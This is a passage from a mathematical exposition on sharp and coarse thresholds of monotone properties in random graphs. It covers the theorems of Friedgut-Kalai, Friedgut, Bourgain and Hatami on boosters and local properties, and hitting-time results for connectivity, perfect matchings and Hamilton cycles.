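f′(p) ≥ c·ln(1/γ)·f(1−f) / [p(1−p)·ln(2/(p(1−p)))],

with c an absolute constant. The slope must be large whenever no single element matters much. The denominator also makes the bound stronger when p is small.

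### What symmetry adds

The theorem of Kahn and colleagues guarantees only one influential element, which is not enough to make a threshold sharp. A dictatorship, where a single element decides the outcome, has one influential element, but its threshold window never shrinks. Symmetry makes all the influences equal, so the theorem's lower bound applies to every element and the total influence is large.

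A property is symmetric if, for any two elements, some rearrangement of the elements moves the first to the second and leaves the property unchanged. Every graph property that doesn't depend on the names of the vertices is symmetric, since renaming vertices can move any possible edge to any other. Containing the edge between vertices 1 and 2 is not a symmetric property, because it refers to particular vertices. Some rearrangements can still change a symmetric property. Tribes is symmetric, for example, although swapping two members of different tribes changes it.

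With equal influences, a lower bound on the largest is a lower bound on all N of them. The factor 1/N cancels in the sum, and the Russo–Margulis lemma gives

f′(p) ≥ a·f(1−f)·ln N

for some constant a > 0. Dividing by f(1−f) turns the left-hand side into the slope of ln(f/(1−f)), the logarithm of the odds. Between f = 10% and f = 90% the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, so their logarithm rises by 2·ln 9, about 4.4. It rises at a rate of at least a·ln N, and the window is therefore at most

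4.4/(a·ln N)

wide.

This is the argument of Friedgut and Kalai, who proved a conjecture of Linial. Their theorem, with N for the number of elements, covers every symmetric monotone property. If the property has probability greater than ε at p, then it has probability greater than 1 − ε at

q = p + c₁·log(1/2ε)/log N,

where c₁ is an absolute constant. For graphs on n vertices, log N is about 2·log n, so one can write log n in the denominator and adjust the constant.

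The constant matters at any realistic size. Rossignol (2005), in *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, followed the steps of Friedgut and Kalai with as little loss as he could and obtained a window of at most 15.4/ln N. This exceeds 1 until N reaches about five million, so it gives no information for smaller sets. He then replaced the hypercontractive inequality with a related one and brought the constant a as close to 2 as desired for large N, which gives a window of about 2.2/ln N. But his bound approaches this form slowly, and it guarantees a window no wider than 0.42 for a million elements and 0.23 for a billion. A researcher who knows only that a property is monotone and symmetric can therefore predict very little about how steep its curve is at these sizes.

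### Why tribes limits the bound

Only the constant in this theorem can be improved for symmetric properties in general, because tribes is symmetric and its window has order 1/ln N. Rossignol's *Arbitrary threshold widths for monotone symmetric properties* constructs symmetric properties with windows of essentially any order from 1/ln N, as for tribes, down to 1/√N, as for majority. The construction replaces each element of one property with a separate copy of another, for instance by taking a majority vote among many tribes systems. The probability curve of the combined property is the composition of the two original curves, so their slopes multiply.

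Graph properties have more symmetry than tribes. Dividing the possible edges of a graph into tribes would not give a graph property, because renaming the vertices would change which edges are grouped together. Bourgain and Kalai used this extra symmetry to prove that the window of a monotone graph property is at most of order 1/(ln n)^(2−τ), for any fixed τ > 0. They assume that p does not shrink faster than some power of 1/ln n.

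The tribes and graph bounds differ because a small set of elements can have different numbers of copies in the two settings. Suppose the allowed rearrangements can move a set of t elements to M different positions, and the property is that at least one of these copies is complete. The expected number of complete copies is M·p^t, which is of order one at p = 1/2 when M is about 2^t. Raising p by a fraction 1/t multiplies this number by about e, so the window has width of order 1/t. For tribes, t is about log₂ N. In a graph, a set of edges has the fewest copies when the edges are packed onto as few vertices as possible, as in a clique, where every two vertices are joined. A clique on k vertices has k(k−1)/2 edges. At p = 1/2, the expected number of complete cliques is of order one when k is near 2·log₂ n, so t is about 2·(log₂ n)².

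With a million vertices, for example, the Poisson approximation used for K4 puts the threshold for a clique of 33 vertices at p = 0.495 and for one of 34 at p = 0.507. Each window is about 0.003 wide. This graph has about 500 billion possible edges, and a tribes property on that many elements would have a window about 0.045 wide. Friedgut and Kalai had conjectured that no monotone graph property has a window of larger order than the windows for these cliques, and Bourgain and Kalai proved a bound within a factor (ln n)^τ of the conjectured one.

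The proof of Bourgain and Kalai is notoriously hard. Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* that the standard tools stop working once the total influence exceeds the order of ln N. They found a simpler way past this limit and improved the bound, showing that at p = 1/2, a graph property whose probability stays away from 0 and 1 has total influence of order at least (ln n)²/(ln ln n)².

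A property that is simple to compute also has a wide window. According to Friedgut and Kalai, if a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates can compute a property, its window is at least a constant times p_c/ln M, where M is the size of the circuit. With d layers, the logarithm is raised to the power d − 1. Tribes needs only two layers, but majority's window is far too narrow for any small circuit with a fixed number of layers to compute it.

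### Narrow windows without symmetry

Symmetry conveniently ensures that no element dominates, but a weaker condition is enough. If we add all the elements one at a time in random order, the probability that element k is the one that first makes the property hold is the Shapley value of k, a measure of voting power from game theory. This value also equals the influence of k averaged over all p from 0 to 1, and the N values add up to 1.

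Kalai and Lifshitz prove that if no Shapley value exceeds t, the window's width is at most a constant divided by ln(1/t). In a symmetric property every Shapley value is 1/N, so the bound is again of order 1/ln N. Kalai had already shown that, for properties whose probability at p = 1/2 is 1/2, the window's width tends to 0 exactly when the largest Shapley value does.

Their example of a very unequal vote shows why the influence at a single p can mislead. Suppose a million people vote and the majority wins, unless the margin is below 10,000 votes, in which case the first voter decides alone. At p = 1/2 the margin is typically about 1,000, so this voter is almost always pivotal. But when p is much more than half a percentage point from 1/2, the majority decides. The first voter's Shapley value is therefore only about 1%. The window runs from about 0.495 to 0.505, which is still narrow, though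 about eight times as wide as for a plain majority.

### What "every monotone graph property" means

In the title of Friedgut and Kalai's paper, "sharp" refers to the absolute width of the window. Their theorem shows that this width is at most of order 1/ln n, and so tends to 0, but not that the window becomes narrow relative to p_c. The title is therefore consistent with the fact that containing a K4 is a monotone graph property with a coarse threshold, because "coarse" refers to the width relative to p_c. Both senses remain in use. Kalai and Lifshitz define sharpness by absolute width, and Rossignol divides the width by p_c(1 − p_c).

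For K4 on a million vertices, p_c is about 0.00016, while 1/ln n is 0.072, about 450 times as large. Even if its constant were 1, the theorem would be far less informative than the elementary fact that every window lies between p_c/7 and 4p_c.

Friedgut and Kalai also give a version for small p, which Talagrand's inequality yields as well. It bounds the window by a constant times p_c·ln(1/p_c)/ln n. Relative to p_c, the width is at most of order

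ln(1/p_c)/ln n.

If p_c stays fixed, or shrinks more slowly than every power of 1/n, this ratio tends to 0 and the threshold is sharp in both senses. The ratio can fall slowly. For p_c = 1/ln n, it is 0.19 with a million vertices and 0.12 with a trillion. If p_c shrinks like n^(−b) for some fixed b > 0, the ratio stays at b, and the theorem doesn't show whether the threshold is sharp or coarse. K4, with b = 2/3, is in this range, but so are non-planarity and the giant component, whose thresholds near 1/n are sharp.

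Counting only the pivotal edges that are present still distinguishes sharp thresholds from coarse ones. These are the edges whose removal would destroy the property. An edge is present with probability p, independently of whether it is pivotal, so the expected number of such edges is p·I(p). The width of the window is always at most a constant multiple of p_c, so a threshold is sharp exactly when the average of p·I(p) over the window tends to infinity.

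For K4 this number stays small. Near the threshold, a present edge is pivotal essentially only when it belongs to the graph's only K4, which has six edges. If the expected number of K4s is λ, the probability of exactly one is about λe^(−λ), so p·I(p) is about 6λe^(−λ), which is at most about 2.2. By contrast, the property that some component contains half the vertices of a million-vertex graph has a window of about 0.4% of p_c, which corresponds to an average of about 200 present pivotal edges. In 1999 Friedgut proved that when p·I(p) stays bounded, as it does for K4, the property depends mostly on whether the graph contains certain small subgraphs.

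## Coarse thresholds and Friedgut's theorem on local properties

Containing a triangle is the standard example of a property with a coarse threshold. There are about n³/6 ways to choose three vertices, and when p = c/n, each choice forms a triangle with probability c³/n³. The expected number of triangles is therefore close to c³/6 for every large n.

At this density triangles occur almost independently. Two triangles can influence each other only if they share an edge, and the expected number of such pairs is about c⁵/(4n). For c = 2 and a million vertices that is eight in a million. The number of triangles is therefore nearly Poisson, and the probability of at least one tends to

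1 − e^(−c³/6).

This probability is 10% at c = 0.86, 50% at c = 1.61 and 90% at c = 2.40. The mean degree has to grow by a factor of 2.8 to raise the probability from 10% to 90%, and this factor is the same for a million vertices as for a trillion. The giant component appears at c = 1, where the probability of a triangle is 15%, but the triangle curve has no special feature there.

Letzter (2013), in *The property of having a k-regular subgraph has a sharp threshold*, calls a graph property local if having it means containing at least one graph from a fixed list. In a random-graph model of a language model, a capability that needs only a few components would be a local property.

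Every local property has a coarse threshold. If each listed graph has at most k edges, multiplying p by some factor multiplies f(p) by at most the k-th power of that factor, which is the same bound that makes the threshold for K4 coarse. Raising f(p) from 10% to 90% is a ninefold increase, so p must grow by a factor of at least 9^(1/k), however large the random graph is.

For a triangle this bound is 2.1, but for large k it is close to 1. A clique on 15 vertices has 105 edges, and the probability that a very large graph contains one rises from 10% to 90% as p increases by only 3%. The threshold is still coarse because this 3% does not shrink toward zero as the graph grows.

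### Friedgut's theorem

Nati Linial introduced Friedgut to the question of whether random logical formulas have a sharp threshold for satisfiability, and suggested that he look for general conditions for sharpness. The resulting paper, *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem* (Friedgut, 1999), shows that local properties are essentially the only graph properties with coarse thresholds.

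The word "essentially" is needed because of artificial cases, such as Friedgut's example of the property of having a triangle and at least log n edges. This property is not local, since log n grows without limit. But near the triangle threshold, a graph with a million vertices has hundreds of thousands of edges, so requiring at least 14 makes almost no difference.

Friedgut proved that, at any p where p·I(p) ≤ C, a monotone graph property can be approximated by a list of small graphs. Each graph on the list has at most k edges, where k depends only on the bound C and the allowed error ε > 0. With probability at least 1 − ε, G(n,p) either has the property and contains a listed graph, or lacks the property and contains none.

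The number k depends on C and ε, but not on n or the property. The list may change with n, p and ε. Since only finitely many graphs have at most k edges (ignoring isolated vertices), there are only finitely many possible lists.

Cycles show why k has to depend on C and ε. With p = c/n and c below 1, the expected number of cycles of length j tends to c^j/(2j). Cycles can have any length, so no finite list captures the property of containing a cycle exactly, but long cycles are rare and a list of short ones is usually enough. To bring the expected number of unlisted cycles below 0.01, the list must include cycles up to length 4 at c = 0.5, length 25 at c = 0.9 and about length 265 at c = 0.99. At these values of c, p·I(p) is 0.12, 2.2 and 10.

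A large random graph almost surely contains a cycle when c is above 1. Letzter describes this threshold as coarse but "semi-sharp", because the limiting probability of a cycle rises gradually as c increases to 1 and equals 1 from there on.

The theorem requires p·I(p) to be small at just one value of p. Such a p exists whenever the threshold is coarse, because the average of p·I(p) over the threshold window then stays below a fixed bound for infinitely many n.

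Friedgut also proved a version that is easier to use in proofs. If p·I(p) ≤ C and f(p) is not close to 0 or 1, there is a graph H of bounded size such that adding a copy of H at a specific place raises the probability of the property above 1 − ε. The expected number of copies of H in G(n,p) lies between two positive constants. Such an H is often called a booster, and Letzter calls it the "culprit" for the coarse threshold.

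A copy at a specific place affects the probability differently from a copy somewhere in the graph. Suppose the property is containing two triangles, and the density gives a 50% chance of at least one triangle. If we know only that the graph contains a triangle, the chance of a second one is 31%. If we instead fix vertices 1, 2 and 3 in advance and put a triangle on them, the rest of the graph is still an ordinary random graph, so the chance of another triangle is 50%.

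### How the proof finds the small graphs

Friedgut's proof uses the same kind of Fourier analysis as the proof of the Kahn, Kalai and Linial theorem, adapted to small p. The wave for a single edge now takes a large value when the edge is present and a small value of the opposite sign when it is absent, so its average is still zero. The wave for a set of edges is the product of the waves for its edges. For a monotone property, multiplying each edge set's size by its squared weight and summing over all sets gives p(1−p)·I(p).

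For example, if p·I(p) is at most 2, sets with more than 200 edges have a total squared weight of at most 1%. Discarding these sets therefore leaves a close approximation of the property.

Most of the remaining weight must be on graphs whose expected number of copies is neither very small nor very large. Rare graphs are easy to exclude, because the total squared weight on all copies of such a graph is at most a constant times their expected number. Graphs with very many copies are harder to exclude. By symmetry, every copy of a graph has the same weight. Friedgut compares the sum of the waves of all copies through a given edge with the effect of switching that edge, which is nonzero only when the edge is pivotal. If there are many copies, the sum of their waves is seldom large enough to match such a rare effect, so these copies can hold little weight.

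For example, at the density where the triangle property has probability 1/2, about 69% of the squared weight, excluding the constant term, is on single triangles, 24% on pairs of disjoint triangles and 5.5% on triples. In the limit, all of this weight is on sets of disjoint triangles.

The last step turns these weights back into a property. The sum of the waves over all copies of a graph H depends almost entirely on how many copies of H and of its parts the random graph contains. So random graphs can be sorted into classes by which of the relevant small graphs they contain and how these overlap. Within nearly every class, the property either almost always holds or almost always fails. Friedgut defines a new property that holds for a whole class if the original usually holds there, and fails for the whole class otherwise. He then makes the new property monotone and shows that it stays close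 to the original. The smallest graphs with the new property form the list.

### Coarse thresholds and rational powers of n

The booster also limits where a coarse threshold can lie. If H has v vertices and e edges, its expected number of copies is of order n^v p^e. This number has to stay between two constants, so p is within a constant factor of

n^(−v/e).

The exponent v/e is 1 for the triangle and 2/3 for K4. A coarse threshold for a graph property can therefore occur only near a rational power of n.

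The denominator e is bounded because H has bounded size. Without this bound, the result would be trivial, since any p at a given n is close to n^(−v/e) for some large v and e.

Connectivity has its threshold near (ln n)/n. This differs from 1/n by a factor that tends to infinity, and it is even further from any other power of n whose exponent is a fraction with a bounded denominator. The threshold must therefore be sharp. This follows without analyzing isolated vertices, which determine when the graph becomes connected. The same reasoning would show that a threshold at n^(−1/√2) is sharp.

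The test works in only one direction, because a threshold whose order is a rational power of n can still be sharp. For example, non-planarity and the existence of a giant component of a given size both have sharp thresholds of order 1/n.

### Dropping the symmetry

Friedgut's proof relies on the fact that renaming vertices leaves a graph property unchanged. He conjectured that the approximation by small minimal sets holds for every monotone property, even without this symmetry.

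Small values of p make such properties hard to analyse. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) gives the example of N elements, each present with probability p = 1/N, and the property that at least one is present. This property has a probability of about 63%, and p·I(p) is only about 0.37. At p = 1/2, a low total influence would mean that a few elements nearly decide the outcome. In this example no small set of elements does so, because all the elements in such a set are usually absent, although any single element guarantees the property when it is present.

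Jean Bourgain proved a general result of this kind in an appendix to Friedgut's paper. Suppose f(p) is not close to 0 or 1 and p·I(p) ≤ K. Then there is a set of at most a constant times K elements whose presence raises the probability of the property by at least some δ > 0 that does not depend on N.

Bourgain's theorem covers sets of integers, logical formulas and other structures without the symmetry of graphs, but its conclusion is weaker than Friedgut's. The small set it guarantees may raise the property's probability only slightly, and the theorem doesn't provide a list of small structures whose presence approximates the property. Sharpness is therefore harder to prove, because one has to show that no small set raises the probability even slightly.

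Hatami removed part of this weakness by showing, without assuming symmetry, that for any chosen ε some set of bounded size raises the probability above 1 − ε. His main theorem describes the structure of every property with small total influence, monotone or not, in terms of what he calls pseudo-juntas.

A junta is a property that depends on only a few fixed elements. In a pseudo-junta, the relevant elements can vary with the input. Each set of elements has a test that looks only at that set and, if it succeeds, reveals the state of every element in it. The revealed elements must determine whether the property holds, and their expected number must be at most k. For the property of containing a triangle, each possible triangle can have a test that succeeds when all three of its edges are present. At the density where the graph contains a triangle with probability 1/2, these tests reveal about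 two edges on average.

In Hatami's theorem, the size of the boosting set is at most e raised to the power 10¹²·J²/(α²ε²), where α is the probability of the property and J is 2p(1−p)·I(p) rounded up. With J = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this bound has about 174 trillion digits. For any graph that could exist in practice, a set within this bound could include every possible edge, so the theorem gives information only about the limit of large graphs.

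A property that is not monotone may have no boosting set of bounded size. Hatami's counterexample is the property that an even number of elements are present, again with p = 1/N. Its total influence is small in the same sense, but fixing the state of any bounded set of elements leaves both outcomes with substantial probability. Friedgut's conjecture was still open when Hatami wrote, because he could not turn his structure into a list of small minimal sets without using symmetry.

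*Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) applies pseudo-juntas to the study of algorithms that find nearly satisfying assignments for a certain family of formulas. It uses the fact that a k-pseudo-junta has total influence at most 2k in Hatami's normalisation. On average over such an algorithm's random choices, a fixed proportion of its output bits must be far from every small pseudo-junta.

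Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) strengthened Bourgain's theorem in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* by repairing the weakest step of the Fourier argument. That step is the hypercontractive inequality, which the proof of Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem relies on and which becomes almost useless when p is small. At p = 1/10,000, the wave of a single element has size about 100 when the element is present and 0.01 when it is absent. Even this simplest wave is close to zero on almost all inputs, which the inequality rules out at p = 1/2.

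Keevash and colleagues noticed that all the bad examples depend heavily on a few elements. They call a function global if fixing any small set of elements hardly affects it, and they proved a useful inequality for global functions at every p. This gave them a boost of at least e^(−O(K)), where Bourgain's proof gives e^(−O(K²)). With the constants in the exponents set to 1, the two bounds at K = 10 are about 0.00005 and 4 × 10^(−44). Ben-Or and Linial's tribes construction shows that the new bound has the best possible form.

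In the table, K is an upper bound on p·I(p), and f(p) is bounded away from 0 and 1. The constants in the bounds may depend on ε and on how far f(p) stays from 0 and 1.

| Result | Needs symmetry? | Size of the boosting set | Effect of its presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut | Yes | Bounded in terms of K and ε | Probability above 1 − ε |
| Bourgain's appendix | No | O(K) | Increase of at least e^(−O(K²)) |
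| Hatami | No | e^(O(K²)) | Probability at least 1 − ε |
| Keevash and colleagues | No | O(K) | Increase of at least e^(−O(K)) |

Keevash and colleagues also treated the case where f(p) is close to 0, which earlier methods could not handle. If p·I(p) is less than K·f(p), then some set of at most CK elements raises the probability to at least e^(−CK), where C is an absolute constant. This bound holds however small f(p) is.

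### Proving sharpness by excluding boosters

To prove that a threshold is sharp, one assumes that it is coarse, takes the booster that the theorem provides, and shows that no such booster can exist. Letzter used this method to prove that the threshold for containing a k-regular subgraph, in which every vertex has exactly k edges, is sharp for every fixed k ≥ 3. For k = 2 the threshold is coarse, because a 2-regular subgraph consists of cycles.

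The threshold for containing a k-regular subgraph was already known to be of order 1/n. If it is coarse, then for infinitely many n there is a p of order 1/n at which G(n,p) contains a k-regular subgraph with probability at most 1 − α, but adding a copy of a fixed graph H on specified vertices raises this probability above 1 − α/6. The graph H also appears in G(n,p) with a probability that does not tend to 0.

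This H cannot contain a k-regular subgraph. A k-regular graph on v vertices has kv/2 edges, so its expected number of copies is of order n^(v − kv/2), which tends to 0 when k is at least 3. For k = 2 the exponent is zero, so the argument fails, and triangles and other short cycles do appear at this density.

So adding H can help create a k-regular subgraph only through the edges between H and the rest of the graph. Because p is of order 1/n and H is fixed, the number of these edges is almost always below some constant. Suppose adding H creates a k-regular subgraph that uses m of these edges. They almost surely lead to m different vertices outside H. Deleting H then leaves a subgraph in which these m vertices have degree k − 1 and all others have degree k.

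All sets of m vertices outside H are equally likely to be the outside vertices, so for some fixed δ > 0, a random set of m vertices has such an almost k-regular subgraph with probability at least δ, even when the graph has no k-regular subgraph. If m is even, m/2 random edges can join these vertices in pairs and complete the subgraph. Adding m/2 random edges to the whole graph would therefore raise the probability of the property by a fixed amount.

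But a few random edges cannot have such an effect, because the number of edges in G(n,p) already varies by about the square root of its mean. With a million vertices and a mean degree of 4, the number of edges typically differs from its mean of 2 million by about 1,400, so adding ten random edges makes almost no difference. This contradiction proves that the threshold is sharp.

(If m is odd, k must be odd as well, because the degrees in a graph add up to an even number. Letzter then replaces the m vertices by m(k−1) neighbours, which is an even number, and the argument works as before.)

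The proof compares adding a copy of H with adding random edges. A graph property has a coarse threshold only if adding a few edges in a special arrangement can make the property much more likely than adding the same number at random.

Boosters are sometimes harder to exclude. Ramsey properties concern colourings of a graph's edges. One example is the property that every colouring with r colours contains a single-coloured copy of a given graph. According to *Sharp thresholds for Ramsey properties* (2022), in the more than twenty years since Friedgut's theorem, researchers had settled whether the threshold is sharp for only a handful of these properties. Friedgut and Michael Krivelevich showed that it is sharp for all trees except stars and one small case.

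### Sharp thresholds without a known location

Friedgut's theorem shows that a threshold window is narrow but does not locate it. Letzter's proof that k-regular subgraphs have a sharp threshold, for example, gives no value for that threshold. A k-regular subgraph always lies inside the k-core, the largest subgraph in which every vertex has degree at least k, so it cannot appear before the k-core does. Sharpness does not determine whether the two thresholds coincide, but *k-regular subgraphs near the k-core threshold of a random graph* (2018) later showed that, for large k, the gap between them in mean degree is at most exponentially small in k.

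The same limitation applies to random k-SAT, the problem that motivated Friedgut. A random k-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and rn random clauses. Each clause names k variables, some of them negated, and requires at least one of the k conditions to hold. Adding clauses makes a formula less likely to be satisfiable, and Friedgut proved that this change is sharp. For each k there is a function r_k(n) such that, for any fixed ε > 0, large random formulas are almost surely satisfiable at r = r_k(n) − ε and almost surely unsatisfiable at r = r_k(n) + ε.

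As Perkins points out, the theorem leaves open whether r_k(n) converges to a constant or keeps fluctuating between fixed bounds as n grows. The transition is narrow at each large n, but the theorem does not justify assuming that a value of r_k measured at one size holds at another.

The same is true of graph colouring. Achlioptas and Friedgut used the theorem to show that the threshold for q-colourability is sharp in this sense for q ≥ 3. At density 1/n, a fixed graph has a real chance of appearing only if none of its components has more than one cycle, and every such graph is 3-colourable, so a small subgraph cannot prevent a colouring with three or more colours. With two colours, a triangle is enough to prevent one, and the threshold is coarse. For three colours the change happens within a narrow window, but whether that window approaches a fixed location has been an open problem since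 1960.

Knowing that a threshold is sharp can still help to locate it. If the probability of a property at some density p stays above a small positive constant as n grows, sharpness implies that the property almost surely holds at any density a fixed percentage above p. Keevash and colleagues showed that, for properties that no small set of elements strongly affects, even a very small probability at p limits how far above p the threshold can be, though only to within a factor that may be large.

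*Sharp thresholds for spanning regular subgraphs* (2025) locates the thresholds for certain regular subgraphs that include every vertex of the random graph. Locating them requires separate arguments, but Friedgut's theorem then makes it fairly straightforward to check that they are sharp. The results also give sharp thresholds for square and triangular lattices that span the graph.

*Property B for random non-uniform hypergraphs* (2026) applies the method to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. A hypergraph has property B if one can colour its vertices with two colours so that every edge contains both colours. Edges of different sizes can have different probabilities, so the threshold is a set of probabilities that rise or fall together. The proof follows Friedgut's to rule out a coarse threshold for the failure of property B, then uses the sharpness to conclude that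 the hypergraphs in question are almost surely 2-colourable.

The theorem depends on independent edges, so random graphs with dependent edges need their own analysis. In a random Borsuk graph, the vertices are random points on a sphere and an edge joins two points if they are nearly opposite, so the edges are not independent. *Thresholds for colouring the random Borsuk graph* (2026) finds that some colouring thresholds for these graphs are sharp, some are coarse, and some are semi-sharp, like the threshold for cycles in G(n,p).

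## Properties that appear when the last local obstacle disappears

Friedgut's theorem implies that connectivity has a sharp threshold, but a direct calculation gives more, including the limiting shape of the whole probability curve. The calculation starts with isolated vertices, which have no edges. A graph with an isolated vertex cannot be connected, and a large random graph near the threshold is almost never disconnected without having one.

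### Counting isolated vertices

A vertex is isolated when all n − 1 of its possible edges are absent. This has probability (1−p)^(n−1), or about e^(−pn) when p is small, so the expected number of isolated vertices is about n·e^(−pn). This number equals 1 at p = (ln n)/n, which suggests writing

p = (ln n + c)/n,

where c is now a fixed number, positive or negative, and no longer the mean degree. The expected number of isolated vertices is then close to e^(−c).

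Whether one vertex is isolated is almost independent of whether another is. Two given vertices are both isolated when 2n − 3 possible edges are absent, one fewer than 2(n − 1) because the vertices share the possible edge between them. The joint probability therefore exceeds the product of the separate probabilities by a factor of only 1/(1−p). Filmus (2019) does the same calculation for sets of any fixed size ℓ in *Random Graphs — Week 5*. The expected number of sets of ℓ isolated vertices tends to e^(−cℓ)/ℓ!, which matches a Poisson distribution with mean e^(−c). The number of isolated vertices is therefore Poisson in the limit, and the probability that there are none tends to exp(−e^(−c)).

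A disconnected graph without isolated vertices must have a component with between 2 and n/2 vertices. Every component contains a tree that joins all its vertices, and by Cayley's formula there are k^(k−2) possible trees on k given vertices. The expected number of components with k vertices is therefore at most

(number of sets of k vertices) × k^(k−2) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(k(n−k)),

where the last factor is the probability that no edge leaves the set. For k = 2 this is about (ln n)·e^(−2c)/(2n). With a million vertices and c = 0, it comes to seven in a million, while the expected number of isolated vertices is 1. For larger fixed k the bound is smaller still.

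When k grows with n, the choice of set and tree contributes a factor of at most about n(e·ln n)^k. Such a set has at least kn/2 possible edges to the other vertices, and for c = 0 the chance that all of them are absent is at most of order n^(−k/2), small enough that the product of the two factors tends to 0. Filmus shows that the sum over all k from 2 to n/2 also tends to 0. The probability that the graph is connected therefore has the same limit as the probability that it has no isolated vertices, exp(−e^(−c)).

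Erdős and Rényi first proved this limit in *On random graphs I* (1959), for graphs with a fixed number of edges. They wrote that number as (n ln n)/2 + cn, so their c is half as large and their formula contains e^(−2c). They based their proof on a lemma they called "rather surprising": almost every graph with this many edges consists of one connected piece and some isolated vertices.

### A sharp threshold with a wide window

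The limiting probability exp(−e^(−c)) is 10% at c = −0.83, 50% at c = 0.37 and 90% at c = 2.25. The threshold window is therefore about 3.1/n wide. Since p_c is close to (ln n)/n, the relative width is about 3.1/ln n, which tends to 0, so the threshold is sharp. But ln n grows very slowly, and the limit law gives these values:

| Vertices | Mean degree at 10% | Mean degree at 50% | Mean degree at 90% | Window divided by (ln n)/n |
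|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 22% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.9 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 15% |

With a million vertices, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as the graph grows from about 6.5 million edges to 8.0 million. Reducing the relative width to 1% would take about 10^134 vertices, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

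At realistic sizes, a sharp threshold can have a wider window than a coarse one. In a random graph with a million vertices, the window for connectivity, measured relative to p_c, is about seven times as wide as the 3% window for the appearance of a 15-vertex clique.

### Properties that arrive with a particular edge

In the random graph process, the hitting time of a monotone property is the first step at which it holds. Erdős and Rényi found that the limiting distribution of the hitting time for connectivity follows the same curve as above. With a million vertices, this hitting time commonly differs by several hundred thousand edges from one run to the next. In almost every run, however, the graph becomes connected at exactly the step when the last isolated vertex gains an edge.

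Filmus sketches a proof that follows the graph as p rises from (ln n − ln ln n)/n to (ln n + ln ln n)/n. At the start of this interval, the graph almost surely consists of a giant component and about ln n isolated vertices. By the end, it is almost surely connected. The graph could stay disconnected after the last isolated vertex disappears only if two isolated vertices had joined each other. There are about (ln n)²/2 pairs of isolated vertices, and each pair gains an edge during the interval with probability about 2(ln ln n)/n. For a million vertices, the chance that any pair does so is about 1 in 2,000. Every isolated vertex therefore almost surely joins the giant component directly, and the graph becomes connected when the last one joins.

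Frieze and Karoński (2023), in *Connectivity*, call this result the precursor to several similar ones. A perfect matching is a set of edges that covers every vertex exactly once, which requires n to be even. Bollobás and Thomason proved in 1985 that a perfect matching almost surely appears with the edge that removes the last isolated vertex, so it has the same limiting probability curve as connectivity. Two vertices of degree 1 with the same neighbour would also prevent a perfect matching, but the expected number of such pairs is only about (ln n)²·e^(−2c)/(2n), or 0.0001 for a million vertices at c = 0.

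A Hamilton cycle passes through every vertex once and returns to its start, so every vertex needs at least two edges. Bollobás in 1984, and independently Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi in 1985, proved that a Hamilton cycle almost surely appears at the step when the minimum degree reaches 2. Vertices of degree 1 outnumber isolated vertices by a factor of about ln n, so they take longer to disappear. According to León and Liu (2026), in *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles in the random hypergraph process*, Komlós and Szemerédi found the limiting probability for a graph with

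(n/2)(ln n + ln ln n + c)

edges, and it is again exp(−e^(−c)). For a million vertices, the probability of a Hamilton cycle reaches 50% at a mean degree of about 17, compared with 14 for connectivity.

A hitting-time theorem reduces a difficult global question to counting vertices of low degree, and that count gives both the location of the threshold and the shape of the curve. *On the hitting time of Hamiltonicity in bipartite Dirac graphs* (2026) describes such a theorem as the strongest result one can ask for, because it identifies the exact obstruction.

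Adding a single edge produces each of these properties, but the underlying quantities hardly change at that step. Just before the graph becomes connected, its largest component almost surely has n − 1 vertices. The edge that completes a perfect matching joins the last isolated vertex to another vertex, so the previous graph already had a matching that covered all but those two. Removing the last edge added to a Hamilton cycle leaves a path through every vertex, which the previous graph already contained.

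### Why expansion leaves no other obstacle

A proof that a Hamilton cycle exists must show that a random graph with minimum degree 2 has no larger structure that prevents one. *Long paths and Hamiltonicity in random graphs* (Krivelevich, 2015) gives a proof based on expansion, meaning that every set of vertices that is not too large has many neighbours outside it.

When the minimum degree reaches 2, the average degree is already close to ln n. Krivelevich shows that fewer than n^0.3 vertices have a degree below a small fixed multiple of ln n, and that no path of four or fewer edges joins any two of them. These vertices have at least two neighbours each and are too far apart to share any. All other vertices have many edges, spread widely over the graph. Therefore, every set S of at most n/4 vertices has at least 2|S| neighbours outside S.

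Suppose that such a graph has no Hamilton cycle, and take a longest path in it. All neighbours of the path's last vertex are on the path, since otherwise there would be a longer path. If the last vertex has an edge to an earlier vertex x, adding this edge and removing the path edge that follows x gives a new path through the same vertices with a different end. Lajos Pósa introduced this operation, called a rotation, in 1976. Repeated rotations produce a set R of possible ends. Pósa showed that every neighbour of R outside R comes immediately before or after a member of R on the original path, so R has fewer than 2|R| such neighbours. By expansion, R therefore contains more than n/4 vertices.

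Applying the same argument to the other end of each new path gives at least n²/32 pairs of vertices, about a sixteenth of all pairs, that are the two ends of some longest path. An edge between the vertices of any such pair would close the path into a cycle. If this cycle is not a Hamilton cycle, some edge leads out of it, because an expanding graph of this kind is connected. Opening the cycle next to that edge then gives a longer path.

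Adding a few random edges would almost surely include one of these useful pairs, and repeating this at most n times would complete a Hamilton cycle, but a hitting-time theorem allows no extra edges. Krivelevich instead starts with a sparse part of the graph that still expands and looks for useful edges among those left out. For a given sparse part, the chance that a graph with m edges contains none of that part's useful edges is at most about e^(−m/17). This is small enough to rule out failure across all possible sparse parts, so the graph almost surely already contains every edge needed for a Hamilton cycle.

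### Covering the vertices with triples or cliques

The corresponding result for hypergraphs took decades to prove. In 1979 Eli Shamir asked how many random hyperedges, each joining r of n vertices, are needed before some of them form a perfect matching. In 2008 Anders Johansson, Jeff Kahn and Van Vu proved that the answer has order n ln n. In *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem* (2019), Kahn found the constant factor and showed that the threshold is about (n ln n)/r hyperedges. For r = 3 and a million vertices, this is about 4.6 million triples.

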